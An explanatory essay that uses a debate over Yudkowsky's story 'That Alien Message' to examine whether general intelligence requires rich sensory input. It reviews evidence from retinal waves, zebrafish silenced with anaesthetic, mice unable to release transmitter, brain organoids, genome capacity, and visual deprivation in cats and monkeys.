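# Does a mind need rich sensory experience to become generally intelligent? The evidence from deprivation

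## The claim that a mind starved of data could not work

Sensory deprivation is the removal or severe reduction of input through one or more senses. Researchers have studied it in animals raised in darkness, in people born blind or deaf, and in adults who volunteered to spend days in monotonous conditions. Their results bear on the old question of how much of a mind comes from experience and how much is innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) places that question at the centre of the dispute between Rationalism and Empiricism. A narrower question is whether a mind that received almost no sensory data could become generally intelligent, meaning able to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of tasks.

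### A story and a reply

The narrower question came up in an argument in the comments on *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. The story is a parable about how much a good enough thinker could learn from very little data. It is set in a world where the average person is about as clever as today's brightest few per cent. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each grows brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, which conveys one bit. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits.

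Analysts notice that the sequence almost repeats at regular intervals, and they lay it out as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. One of their two leading theories treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that merely fit the noise, they show fresh students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and the objects have moved, as the five-dimensional theory allows. The third grid provides information about accelerations, which leads the physicists to make major revisions to their physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as they expected.

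Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his senses efficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" (a hypothetical reasoner, far beyond any human, that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) could watch webcam video of a falling apple and have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

A commenter called Caledonian2 objected that humans can analyse the signal only because their senses supply far richer data than the signal does. Einstein's mind worked, Caledonian2 argued, because the world had bombarded him from birth with the data that a neural network needs to organise itself. People who perceived nothing except the signal would have "cannibalized themselves for data" soon after the first frame. Caledonian2 predicted that Einstein would "just go mad and die" if he were uploaded to a very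 fast computer and shown one frame a decade.

Caledonian2 had a point about the story, because its analysts are not deprived of anything. They grow up in families, go to school and look at the sky, and the flickering stars are one more experience among many. Their senses also supply far more data than the stars do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which collects estimates of information rates in the nervous system, gives roughly ten million bits a second for one human retina and cites Zheng and Meister's figure of about a billion for all the senses together. At the retina's rate, all seven grids would take about three seconds to transmit.

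The gap is much smaller at later stages of processing. Zheng and Meister estimate a person's total behavioural output at about ten bits a second. Other researchers dispute that number, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* still puts the step-by-step stage of human thought at only tens of bits a second. So most sensory input never shows up in anything a person says or does, and we cannot infer from the amount of input how much of it the mind needed.

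### Three claims that can come apart

The reply is only two or three paragraphs long, and it contains at least three different claims.

1. The developmental claim: a mind cannot form without rich sensory data.
2. The maintenance claim: a mind already formed breaks down when its input nearly stops.
3. The exhaustion claim: a mind given sparse data soon extracts all there is in them and can learn nothing more.

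Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose a child needs rich sensory experience to develop a working mind, but an adult could spend years in a dark cell, stay sane, and keep drawing new conclusions from a handful of photographs. Then only the developmental claim is true. If inherited growth builds the mind almost unaided, but the mind breaks down within a month of losing sensory input, even though it was still learning from the little data it had, then only the maintenance claim is true. And if a mind can develop and stay content on very little input, but soon learns everything it can from that input, then only the third claim is true.

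The three claims also weaken Yudkowsky's argument to different degrees. His superintelligence already exists when the webcam is turned on. If the developmental claim is true, somebody had to supply it with rich data beforehand. That constrains how to build one, but the superintelligence could still draw the inferences he describes from the apple. The maintenance claim is a problem for the uploaded Einstein, and for a machine only if machines deteriorate without sensory input the way people are said to.

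Only the remaining claim, about exhaustion, contradicts Yudkowsky. He grants that finite data carry finite information, and on his account one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he denies that any human has come close to this limit, so the disagreement is over how "soon" exhaustion would come. Caledonian2 gave a reason to expect it soon further down the thread, where another commenter had listed what an AI might infer from a video of a falling rock: "It takes a very wide knowledge base to be able to derive additional information." This is a much better argument than the image of a mind eating its own memories, because remembering something does not use it up. A thinker can still run out of new conclusions, and how quickly that happens depends on what the thinker already assumes.

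### Measuring intelligence in a deprived subject

Psychologists disagree about whether general intelligence depends on a single capacity. One commenter under *That Alien Message* doubted that it is one thing, and suspected that humans have "just a bunch of tricks" for getting around in the world. The definition still holds if the commenter is right, since anyone with enough good tricks will cope with many different tasks. But if intelligence is a collection of tricks, losing a sense might remove some of them and leave the rest intact.

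The usual measure for adults and older children is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Testers set the average of a reference sample at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 means only that a person scored two standard deviations above that sample's average. Infants can't take such a test, so an examiner finds the age at which typical infants do what this infant does, divides it by the infant's real age and multiplies by 100. The result is called a developmental quotient. A one-year-old who does what typical eight-month-olds do scores 67. With animals, researchers count the trials an animal takes or the errors it makes while learning a task, such as running a maze or telling two shapes apart.

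All of these measures work best on people who have led ordinary lives. Infant tests include following a moving object with the eyes, stacking blocks and copying sounds. A blind baby fails to follow the object, a deaf baby fails to copy the sounds, and a baby who has never been handed a block may fail to stack them for lack of practice. Common IQ tests combine verbal questions with pictures and patterns, and the overall score can hide large differences between the two kinds of ability, even in people with all their senses. A commenter in the same thread reported verbal and performance scores thirty points apart, and said the testers declined to give an overall score for that reason.

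The clearest evidence of the problem comes from rats that grew up without vision. *Experience and Brain Development*, a review by Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), reports that these rats later did badly on visual tasks. Their difficulty depended on particular features of the task, such as the relation among the elements of a pattern, and not simply on how many trials the task took to learn. They showed no impairment on tasks of similar complexity that used other senses. An experimenter who used only visual tests would have mistaken this specific deficit for low general intelligence.

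The same review describes a human parallel. For at least two weeks after surgeons removed their cataracts, people who had been blind from birth could tell a square from a triangle only by counting the corners. Their sight was still very poor, but counting corners was a rather clever way around the problem, though they would have failed a timed test.

Tests can also overstate intelligence. An animal that learns one maze after months of training has shown only that it can learn that maze. Demonstrating general intelligence requires evidence from tasks that have little in common, and many deprivation experiments did not include such a range of tasks.

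### What "rich" and "self-organise" mean

Rich experience is input that is plentiful, varied and structured, and that responds to what the learner does. Ordinary childhood supplies all four properties at once, so it is easy to forget that they are separate. An untuned television supplies a lot of data with no structure worth learning. A film is structured and varied but does not respond to the viewer. Yudkowsky's star signal has structure but very little else, because it is scarce and for most of the story the humans have no way to answer it.

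The last property may matter more than it seems. Another commenter objected that one image cannot show how a thing behaves when its circumstances change: "You need to DROP a rock, and compare it to an undropped rock." A learner whose input responds to its actions can make that comparison itself, while one that only watches has to wait until both cases happen to occur.

Experimenters have deliberately separated some of these properties. Greenough and colleagues describe cats raised seeing only lines at a single orientation. These cats had light and structure but little variety, and nerve cells in their visual cortex came to fire most strongly at lines near the angle they had grown up with. Later studies qualified this result somewhat but did not overturn its main finding. Other cats grew up under a strobe lamp with flashes so brief that they saw a series of still pictures. Cells sensitive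 to movement were much rarer in those animals. Neither group lacked light, so asking how much data the cats received would not have identified what they were missing.

Caledonian2 also said that a neural network needs data to self-organise. Self-organisation is the formation of ordered structure in a network through its own growth and activity, with or without outside input. A newborn rat's muscles give a simple example. At first, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but over the next two weeks each fibre loses all but one of these connections. Some experiments suggest that this process requires the nerve cells to fire, but the firing need not come from the senses. *From Sensation to Action*, a review of brain plasticity, describes "experience-independent" change, which is driven mostly by genes, with a contribution from spontaneous activity (firing that no outside stimulus causes).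 Whether a network needs outside data to organise itself is therefore an empirical question, and Caledonian2 assumed the answer.

### Timing, and what a species can count on

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a stronger and more lasting effect than it has later. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, require only that the experience shape a trait more at that time than at others, and they allow that later experience may still modify the result. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* reserves "critical" for windows in which experience makes permanent changes. It places language under both headings, because adults can learn a new language, but people who never heard certain speech sounds during the critical period permanently lose the ability to tell them apart. The distinction matters to the developmental claim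 because a mind deprived during a merely sensitive period would be late and perhaps somewhat worse, while the loss could be permanent only if the period were critical, and then only for whatever that period governs.

Greenough and colleagues thought that the idea of windows explained little, and they proposed classifying development by the kind of information the brain stores. Experience-expectant development uses information that every member of a species can be expected to encounter, such as borders between light and dark. The brain grows an excess of synapses (connections between nerve cells) ahead of time, and activity from experience determines which ones survive. Experience-dependent development stores information specific to one individual, such as where the food is in its valley. The brain forms new synapses in response to these events. Language again involves both, since nearly every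 child hears or sees some language, but the vocabulary depends on the family.

Greenough and colleagues argue that evolution could favor brains that depend on expected experience because the genes then need to specify only the rough wiring. Experience fills in the detail, and the senses end up sharper than a fixed plan could have made them. This works very well nearly all the time, but the rare animal that grows up in the dark suffers permanent damage.

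For the 2008 argument, this means that damage after deprivation may show what one species needs to develop without showing what minds in general need. Even among mammals, the findings differ. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* notes that adult mice can still shift control of the visual cortex from one eye to the other, while adult cats apparently cannot, though researchers may just not have found a way to show it in cats.

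The other consequence is that some of Einstein's data came from his ancestors. A prior is what a learner assumes or is built to expect before it sees any data, and in the evolutionary models that Frankenhuis and Walasek describe, organisms inherit theirs. Organisms whose ancestors lived among predators for long enough may grow defences by default and drop them only on strong evidence of safety. In that sense a newborn brain already holds information about the world, acquired through evolution, which Caledonian2 left out by counting only the data that came in after birth.

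Some experiences fit neither category. In many reptiles, the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the young, and that temperature is neither shared by the whole species nor unique to an individual. Frankenhuis and Walasek also quote Greenough's team as admitting that the scheme is probably much simpler than reality.

### What deprivation can and cannot prove

If X is necessary for general intelligence, then no mind has general intelligence without X, so a single generally intelligent mind that lacked X would refute the claim. Poor outcomes in deprived subjects cannot establish it, however many subjects there are, because we would also expect those outcomes if X were merely helpful or if something else went wrong at the same time.

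Deprivation usually changes more than sensory experience. Greenough and colleagues note that rearing animals in the dark can also disturb hormonal rhythms, feeding and the parents' behaviour, and that it damages the retina in some species. Sewing the eyelids shut avoids some of these problems but can lengthen the eyeball and leave the animal short-sighted. The causes are much harder to separate in neglected children, because whoever withholds stimulation has generally withheld food and affection too, and stress does harm of its own.

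The effects of missing experience can sometimes be separated from these confounds. The blind-reared rats failed on visual tasks but did well on comparable tasks in other senses. Hunger or disturbed hormones would be unlikely to impair only vision, so this deficit points to the missing visual experience. A general deficit would be harder to interpret because almost anything could have caused it.

For a counterexample to refute the claim that intelligence requires X, the subject must have lacked X from so early that a few months of normal life can't explain their intelligence, and must show that intelligence across different kinds of tasks. Even then, the case refutes only the claim about X. The animal behaviour researchers Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen would raise a songbird that never heard its own species, and if it sang the right song the following spring, they called the song innate.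 The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that the experiment showed only that the bird could do without the factors the experimenter had removed. Tinbergen came to agree, and wrote that the conclusion "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. By the same reasoning, a brilliant person born blind proves that sight is unnecessary for intelligence, but hearing, touch, movement and language may still be necessary.

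Even if some people become intelligent without sight and others without hearing, everyone might still need one or the other, or at least some sense that supplies structured input, with one sense substituting for another. To refute this, one would need a mind that became intelligent without any of these senses.

No mind starved of data has ever lived. Lickliter (2018), in *The influence of prenatal experience on behavioral and social development*, argues that experience shapes an animal before birth, so even a newborn does not start from nothing. The most severe human deprivation on record is also mild compared with the deprivation in the story. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reproduces an older table of sensory rates, which gives ten million bits a second for vision, a million for touch and a hundred thousand for hearing. On those figures, a person who can neither see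 nor hear still takes in about a million times as much data as the flickering stars supplied.

Claims that experience is necessary also differ in strength, which is easy to overlook. *Cognitive Functioning of Children in Out-of-Home Care* describes experience-expectant development as stages that "will not happen" unless a certain experience comes at a certain time. *Psychobiology of plasticity*, which reports that animals with enriched early lives did better on several tests of learning, makes a weaker claim: sufficiently rich experience "may be necessary" for an animal to develop its full behavioural potential. A mind can fall well short of its full potential and still be generally intelligent. Caledonian2 needed the stronger claim, that without the data there would have been no working mind at all, and needed it to hold for every kind of mind, because Yudkowsky's moral was about a machine.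 That breadth makes the claim easier to refute, since a single exception of any species or construction would be enough.

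## What forms in a brain before it senses anything

Biologists can use real brains to check Caledonian2's assumption about self-organisation. Much of the wiring exists before the eyes open, and experimenters can block the activity that supposedly shapes it and see what still grows.

### How a brain gets its connections

Gene activity first determines which cells in an embryo become neurons (nerve cells), what type each one becomes and where it settles. Every neuron then grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its signals, and its tip follows chemical cues to a target region. These cues guide axons from the eye to the right part of the brain and arrange them in roughly the right order, so that neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. The resulting map is blurred because each axon spreads its branches too widely.

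Then the neurons begin to fire without any stimulus. A connection tends to strengthen when the cells at both ends are active together, and to weaken and disappear when they fire at unrelated times, which sharpens the map. Once the senses work, sensory input keeps adjusting the connections in much the same way and fits the circuits to the animal's surroundings.

Researchers disagree about how much each of these steps contributes. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, describe a prominent view that genes supply only a rudimentary network, which activity then wires into functional circuits. Their own experiments on fish are the strongest evidence against this view. The best evidence for it comes from the eyes of newborn mice.

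### Waves in a closed eye

Mice are born blind and open their eyes about two weeks later. Until then, ripples of activity cross the retina. The cells that fire are the retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, and each burst spreads from neighbour to neighbour. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* distinguishes three stages:

| Stage | When | What drives the waves | What they look like |
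|---|---|---|---|
| I | From day 16 of gestation to birth | Direct electrical junctions between cells, and receptors for the transmitter acetylcholine | Diffuse and variable |
| II | Roughly the first ten days after birth | Acetylcholine from starburst amacrine cells, a type of cell inside the retina | Slow and coherent, about one a minute |
| III | From about day 10 | Glutamate, another transmitter, from bipolar cells | Faster, reaching cells that signal light and cells that signal darkness in turn |

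The timing of retinal waves can help organise the brain's visual connections. Neighbouring ganglion cells fire almost together during a wave, while distant ones fire at different moments. If a brain cell keeps the inputs that fire together and loses the rest, it ends up connected to one small patch of the retina. Timing can also separate the inputs from the two eyes, because their waves seldom coincide. Arroyo and Feller (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry*, review evidence that waves contribute to both kinds of sorting. The waves reach the brain. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* describes imaging in live mice in which waves in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, matched the retinal waves in space and time.

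The pattern may also contain more specific information than which cells are neighbours. Objects ahead of a mouse cast their image on the side of the retina nearest the temple, and as the mouse runs forward, the image slides across the retina towards the nose. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that waves tend to travel in this direction too between the eighth and eleventh days after birth, before the mice have seen anything move. Zhang, Su and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later reported that late stage II and early stage III waves share this bias, even though different transmitters drive them.

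Ge and colleagues also interfered with the waves by blocking the starburst cells. This removed the waves' preferred direction and impaired later development, according to *Eyes Wide Shut*, a Neuroscience News report on the work. That is better evidence than the resemblance alone, which could be an accident of how the retina grows.

*The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* describes mice without a receptor subunit that stage II waves require. These mice lacked the normal waves of the first week, and their retinas almost completely lost their selectivity for horizontal motion. Mice reared in darkness developed it normally, so spontaneous activity was critical and sight hardly mattered. But the mutant mice's later waves, between days 9 and 11, had the same directional bias as those of normal mice. A missing bias therefore can't explain the lost selectivity, and the researchers call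 the mechanism "a mystery". The bias may still matter in the brain, where the retina's signals arrive.

### Fish raised under anaesthetic

If a brain needs neural firing to wire itself, an animal whose neurons have never fired should have a useless brain. This is almost impossible to test in mammals, because a newborn with silent neurons cannot breathe. It is easier to test in zebrafish larvae, which take in oxygen through the skin and develop in days. By the sixth day, a larva can hold its place in a current by turning and swimming in whatever direction its surroundings appear to drift.

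Barabási and colleagues projected moving stripes beneath free-swimming larvae and measured the percentage of turns that went the right way. A fish that turned at random would score 50 per cent. Larvae kept in complete darkness until the test scored a median of 94.9 per cent, against 96.7 for fish raised normally. The dark-raised larvae scored 94 per cent on the first trial, which leaves little time for learning.

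The dark-reared fish still had spontaneous activity, so the team next blocked that too. They kept larvae in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire, from 36 hours after fertilisation until day six. The block began before spontaneous firing, which starts around the third day. Since an anaesthetised larva can't hatch, the researchers dissolved the egg membrane with an enzyme. They changed the solution every twelve hours and threw out a whole dish if any fish in it reacted to light or touch. Recordings from single neurons confirmed that the drug blocked firing.

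The researchers then washed out the drug and tested the fish. The treated fish had a median accuracy of 55 per cent in the first hour, 75 per cent after two hours, 89 per cent after six and 93 per cent after a day, when normally raised fish scored 96 per cent. They also improved over the first few seconds of each trial, as normal fish do when they accumulate evidence about which way the stripes are moving.

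But the fish swam less than half as often as untreated fish, even after a day's recovery, and many had hunched backs and swim bladders that had never inflated. These deformities probably explain part of the reduced swimming. Barabási and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming may also need activity to mature.

The climb from 55 to 93 per cent might still have depended on neural activity. The fish recovered in the dark, so they couldn't have learned the task by watching, but their neurons were firing again, and a few hours of firing might have been enough to finish the wiring. To check, the team imaged the brains of three fish as the drug washed out. If activity had to tune the circuit, cells would first have responded to movement in any direction and only later come to prefer one. Instead, responses to movement and preference for a direction appeared at the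 same time. Fish that had spent just one hour under the drug showed the same pattern, but their responses returned after about 45 minutes, compared with about 90 for the lifelong group. Barabási and colleagues think the drug takes longer to clear after four days. That is a reasonable guess, and three fish is a small sample, but if firing tunes the cells, it is hard to explain why they were tuned as soon as they fired.

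They conclude that the circuits for seeing, for swimming and for connecting the two can develop without any firing. But they caution that tricaine stops sodium-driven spikes, the ordinary signals of neurons, without stopping calcium signals or the spontaneous leakage of transmitter from one cell to the next. They expect these other processes to be critical. So the fish developed without sensory data or spikes, but their cells could still exchange chemical signals.

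Other experiments on fish had broadly similar results. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which researchers removed both eyes of zebrafish a day after fertilisation, before any retinal waves. Neurons in the optic tectum, the fish's main visual area, still formed groups that fired together, though the groups were slightly fewer and slightly less orderly than usual.

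### Mice whose neurons never released transmitter

Mouse geneticists had already blocked the other half of the signalling system, the release of transmitter. In 2000 a team described mice that lacked Munc18-1, a protein neurons need to release it. *Genetic disorders of neurotransmitter release machinery* reports that the mice released no transmitter and that their brains assembled normally in the womb, but that they died immediately after birth because they couldn't breathe. Before then, the layers of the cortex, the main fibre pathways and the synapses had all formed.

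These mice make up for a weakness of the fish experiment, because even the leakage of transmitter had stopped in them. But they died before anyone could test whether their circuits worked, and a brain that looks normal under a microscope may still be wired badly.

Neurons later died throughout these brains, but perhaps not because their connections went unused, so the deaths may not support the maintenance claim. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* reports that neurons without the protein die while still immature, before they have working synapses, and that few of the proteins that change depend on activity. The researchers suspect that neurons need Munc18-1 itself to keep developing. *MUNC18–1 gene abnormalities are involved in neurodevelopmental disorders* reports that when another team reduced the protein suddenly in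 embryos, neurons failed to migrate properly. Related proteins may have compensated for the missing one in the original mice, so Munc18-1 may do more in brain assembly than those mice suggested.

A later experiment avoided the early deaths by silencing only one region. Sando, Bushong and colleagues (2017), in *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission*, studied mice whose hippocampus, an area essential for forming memories, developed with almost no release of glutamate. Some neurons grew smaller branches or made fewer contacts, but the usual pattern of connections largely formed. The mice lived to adulthood, though Medical Xpress (2017) reported that they apparently could not learn.

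The mice's hippocampus had nearly the right wiring but was useless for learning. This doesn't show that activity during development is necessary for learning, because the mice still lacked glutamate as adults. To test that fairly, researchers would need to restore the signalling first, as the fish experiment did, and then see whether the animal can learn.

### Ordered firing in tissue without senses

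Brain organoids are small lumps of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and they contain many of the cell types of a developing brain. They have no eyes, ears or skin, so any ordered activity that appears in them develops without sensory experience.

Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022), in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, placed slices of human organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites. Spontaneous firing appeared within about two weeks on the chip, and by around six months the neurons were firing in synchronised bursts. Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025), in *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, examined the activity within such bursts, which last a few hundred milliseconds each. They called the neurons that fired at least twice in every burst the backbone. On average these made up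 28 per cent of the neurons recorded in eight organoids, and they fired in much the same order from one burst to the next over several hours.

The consistent firing order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the spikes in a way that preserved each neuron's average firing rate and the population's overall rate. Flat cultures, in which mouse neurons had been separated and left to reconnect in a dish, produced bursts but no repeating sequences. Slices of cortex from newborn mice did have sequences. Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that the order comes from the structure that tissue forms as it grows, and the comparison with flat cultures supports this.

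The experiment rules out sensory experience as the cause of the sequences, but not the tissue's own activity. An organoid fires for months, and that firing may have helped to select the connections that produce the sequences. Nor did anyone show that the sequences represent anything. In its press statement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions*, UC Santa Cruz describes the brain as preconfigured with instructions for navigating and interacting with the world. That claim goes well beyond the finding of a repeated firing order in tissue that has never interacted with anything. The senior author, Tal Sharf, is more careful in the same statement, saying that such systems "could serve as a basis" for representing the world.

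### What fits in a genome

The obvious source of all this order is the genome, but the genome is small. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole sequence holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of that has nothing to do with the brain.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on common estimates, something like a hundred trillion synapses. Suppose the genome contained a wiring list that gave, for each neuron, the cells it connects to. Picking one cell out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because two multiplied by itself 36 times is roughly 69 billion. The list would therefore need

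100 trillion × 36 bits = 3.6 quadrillion bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse would be some 17,000 times too much.

Whether a genome can list every connection in a brain depends on the brain's size. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about seven thousand synapses. Listing its connections would take roughly sixty thousand bits, and its genome holds two hundred million, so a worm could in principle inherit the complete list. The human brain has too many connections for the human genome to list them all.

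People can inherit rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to nearby cells of type B" takes very little DNA to encode but can place millions of synapses, because every cell of the relevant type follows it. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they start life with highly structured connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use artificial networks to study how a small genome could produce such a large circuit. They cite spiders, which can build a web soon after birth, as an example of innate ability.

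The same arithmetic shows that the genome cannot store an arbitrary list of every connection, but it doesn't show how many connections have to come from the senses. People sometimes use it to argue that experience must supply whatever the genome leaves out. Experience could supply enough bits. At the rate of ten million bits a second that the previous section gave for a human retina, one eye sends as much raw data in ten minutes as the genome contains. But a brain might instead set most of its synapses by rule and leave many others to chance, provided that it works about equally well however those turn out.

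### How far the fish can take the argument

Following stripes is a narrow skill. Barabási and colleagues rightly stress that it is more than a reflex, since it involves judging motion, accumulating evidence and deciding when to turn. But zebrafish have had to hold their place in streams for a very long time, so evolution had time to build the skill in. General intelligence includes solving problems that no ancestor faced. Barabási and colleagues acknowledge that changes evolution could not anticipate require learning, and that activity is "obviously necessary" for shaping circuits once an animal engages with the world.

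Hunting, another visual skill in zebrafish, does not develop as fully in the dark. Marachlian and colleagues report that zebrafish kept in the dark until day six later hunted less prey than normal fish, and three days of ordinary rearing did not close the gap. A zebrafish larva also has only about a hundred thousand neurons, roughly a millionth of the human number, so its genome has far less wiring to encode, and findings about that wiring may not apply to humans.

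The experiment on silenced fish shows that a nervous system can become organised well enough to guide behaviour without sensory data or spikes. This refutes Caledonian2's general premise about self-organisation. But the experiment didn't test whether the fish could learn anything new, and it leaves open whether the circuits that would make an animal intelligent can form in the same way. Organoids can't settle that either, since they don't think or do anything that a test of intelligence could measure.

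### Does spontaneous activity count as data?

A defender of Caledonian2 could reply that most developing brains generate their own data, so they don't lack it. On this view, a retinal wave is a training example, because it is a patterned input and the network adjusts its connections in response, as it later does with real scenes. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* describes spontaneous activity in these terms, and notes that organised spontaneous activity also appears in the developing cochlea, spinal cord and hippocampus, among other places.

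Computer models show that the idea can work. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott, 2014) used simulated waves to train a model with a learning rule that extracts slowly changing features. The result resembled complex cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. *ReWaRD* (2023) trained artificial image-recognition networks on pictures of simulated waves before giving them any real images. The networks developed features close to those of human visual cortex, and the training helped them about as much as a leading pre-training method. If waves can train an artificial network, they can presumably train a brain. In that case, Caledonian2's only mistake was about where networks must get the data they need.

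The other reading treats the waves as part of the brain's construction. Genes and growth put in place the cells that produce the waves, and apart from random variation, those cells determine the waves' pattern. The waves therefore carry no information from outside. If they run in the direction that scenery will later move, it is because generations of mice ran forwards and natural selection favoured retinas suited to that motion. In this sense, the waves of firing are another way for the genome to shape the brain's wiring.

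The waves also carry very little information. At one a minute, ten days would produce 14,400 waves. If a hundred bits were enough to describe each one, they would total 1.4 million bits, which a human retina can transmit in a fraction of a second. That is about a third of what the flickering stars in Yudkowsky's story had sent when they first stopped.

If neural activity instructs wiring rather than merely permitting growth, changing the pattern of firing should change the wiring, even when the amount of firing stays the same. The result with the starburst cells suggests that the pattern does matter in mice, while the fish suggest that some circuits need neither the pattern nor the firing. Both could easily be true, since the two experiments concern different species and circuits. Replacing the waves with natural visual input at the same age would test whether the waves do anything that sight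 could not do a few days later, but this is very difficult because the retina generates the waves itself.

Caledonian2's account of Einstein needs correcting whichever reading is right, because much of the brain's organising still happens without input from the world during the animal's own life. If the waves are training data, someone building a mind must supply suitable patterns for the network to learn from, though simulated ones might do. If they are a construction method, the builder could skip them and install the finished connections. Either way, the waves provide little knowledge. A wave across a closed eye can prepare an animal to see movement, but it can't teach the animal where to find food or what a word means.

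## Young animals deprived of sight

Zebrafish raised in the dark follow moving stripes almost perfectly on the first trial. Cats and monkeys raised without normal sight do much worse, and how much worse depends on what the experimenter takes away.

### One eye closed, or both

In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens. A closed eyelid dims light only about threefold but prevents the eye from seeing shapes. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981), Wiesel's Nobel lecture, reports that kittens with one eye closed for their first three months were blind in that eye when it was reopened. The problem seemed to be in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports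 that over 98 per cent of the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded there no longer responded to the deprived eye.

Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the eyes compete for cells in the cortex, and that a closed eye loses its connections mainly because the open one takes them over. If disuse alone were the cause, closing both eyes should have ruined both sets of connections. But in kittens with both eyes closed from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes.

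Wiesel's later work on monkeys showed how this happens. At birth, the fibres that carry signals from the two eyes overlap in the cortex. Over the next few weeks they separate into alternating bands about half a millimetre wide, as each fibre loses its branches in the other eye's bands. If one eye is shut, the open eye's fibres keep branches they would normally lose, and the closed eye's fibres lose too many. The open eye's fibres also seem to grow new branches into bands that already belonged to the other eye.

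The anatomist Ray Guillery tested whether competition was responsible. Only one eye can see the strip at the edge of an animal's view. In kittens with one eye closed, the closed eye's cells that relay signals from this strip to the cortex grew to normal size, while those serving the part of the view shared by both eyes shrank. Guillery then destroyed a small patch of retina in the open eye. The closed eye's relay cells that would have competed with input from that patch also grew normally. They had received no more visual input than their shrunken neighbours, so lack of visual experience can't explain the difference.

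Another experiment separated the two effects within a single monkey. Wiesel's group kept it in the dark except for 57 hours in which it saw vertical stripes through one eye, with the other eye closed. Most cells that preferred vertical lines came to respond only to the open eye. Neither eye had given the cells that preferred horizontal lines suitable input, and these cells were divided between the two eyes much as they are when both eyes are shut.

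Unequal input therefore damaged these connections more than an equal lack of input did. But closing both eyes still did harm. After a month, a monkey's cortex looked nearly normal except that very few cells responded to both eyes. After many months, a considerable fraction of cells responded weakly or not at all. Wiesel and Hubel also describe a cat whose eyes had both been closed. They opened one eye for more than a year, but the cat recovered as slowly and inadequately as the cats that had lost the use of only one eye.

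### What darkness does to the timetable

The effect depends heavily on age. Wiesel found that closing an eye for a few days substantially shifted the balance in monkeys younger than six weeks. In the second year of life a shift took months, and in adults even a year and a half of closure had no visible effect on the cortex. Reversing the closure worked only early on. When the researchers opened the closed eye and shut the other at three weeks, nearly all the cells switched to the newly opened eye, but when they waited a year, none did.

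According to *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens following Brief Exposure*, kittens are most vulnerable to visual deprivation at four to five weeks of age, and almost none of this vulnerability remains by some point between four and eight months. The last traces disappear at about a year, according to *Identification of α-Chimaerin as a Candidate Gene for Critical Period Neuronal Plasticity*.

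These ages apply to animals raised in light. Raising cats, rats or mice in total darkness delays the start of the sensitive period and makes it last longer, according to Erchova, Vasalauskaite and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*. The period seems to begin once inhibitory connections in the cortex reach a certain strength, and darkness suppresses a growth protein that helps them mature. Darkness also slows the formation of perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules that surround certain inhibitory cells and make their circuits harder to change. To some extent, then, this development is postponed until the animal can see. Many cells in dark-reared animals go on to develop normal responses once the animals are exposed to light.

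Darkness can sometimes help older animals too. Erchova and colleagues cite evidence that adult rats that had had one eye closed since their eyes first opened recovered sight in it after ten days in the dark. In their own experiment, mice spent a month with one eye closed, and one group then spent a week in darkness. That group recovered perhaps slightly faster, but after three weeks it was no better off than the mice that had not been kept in the dark.

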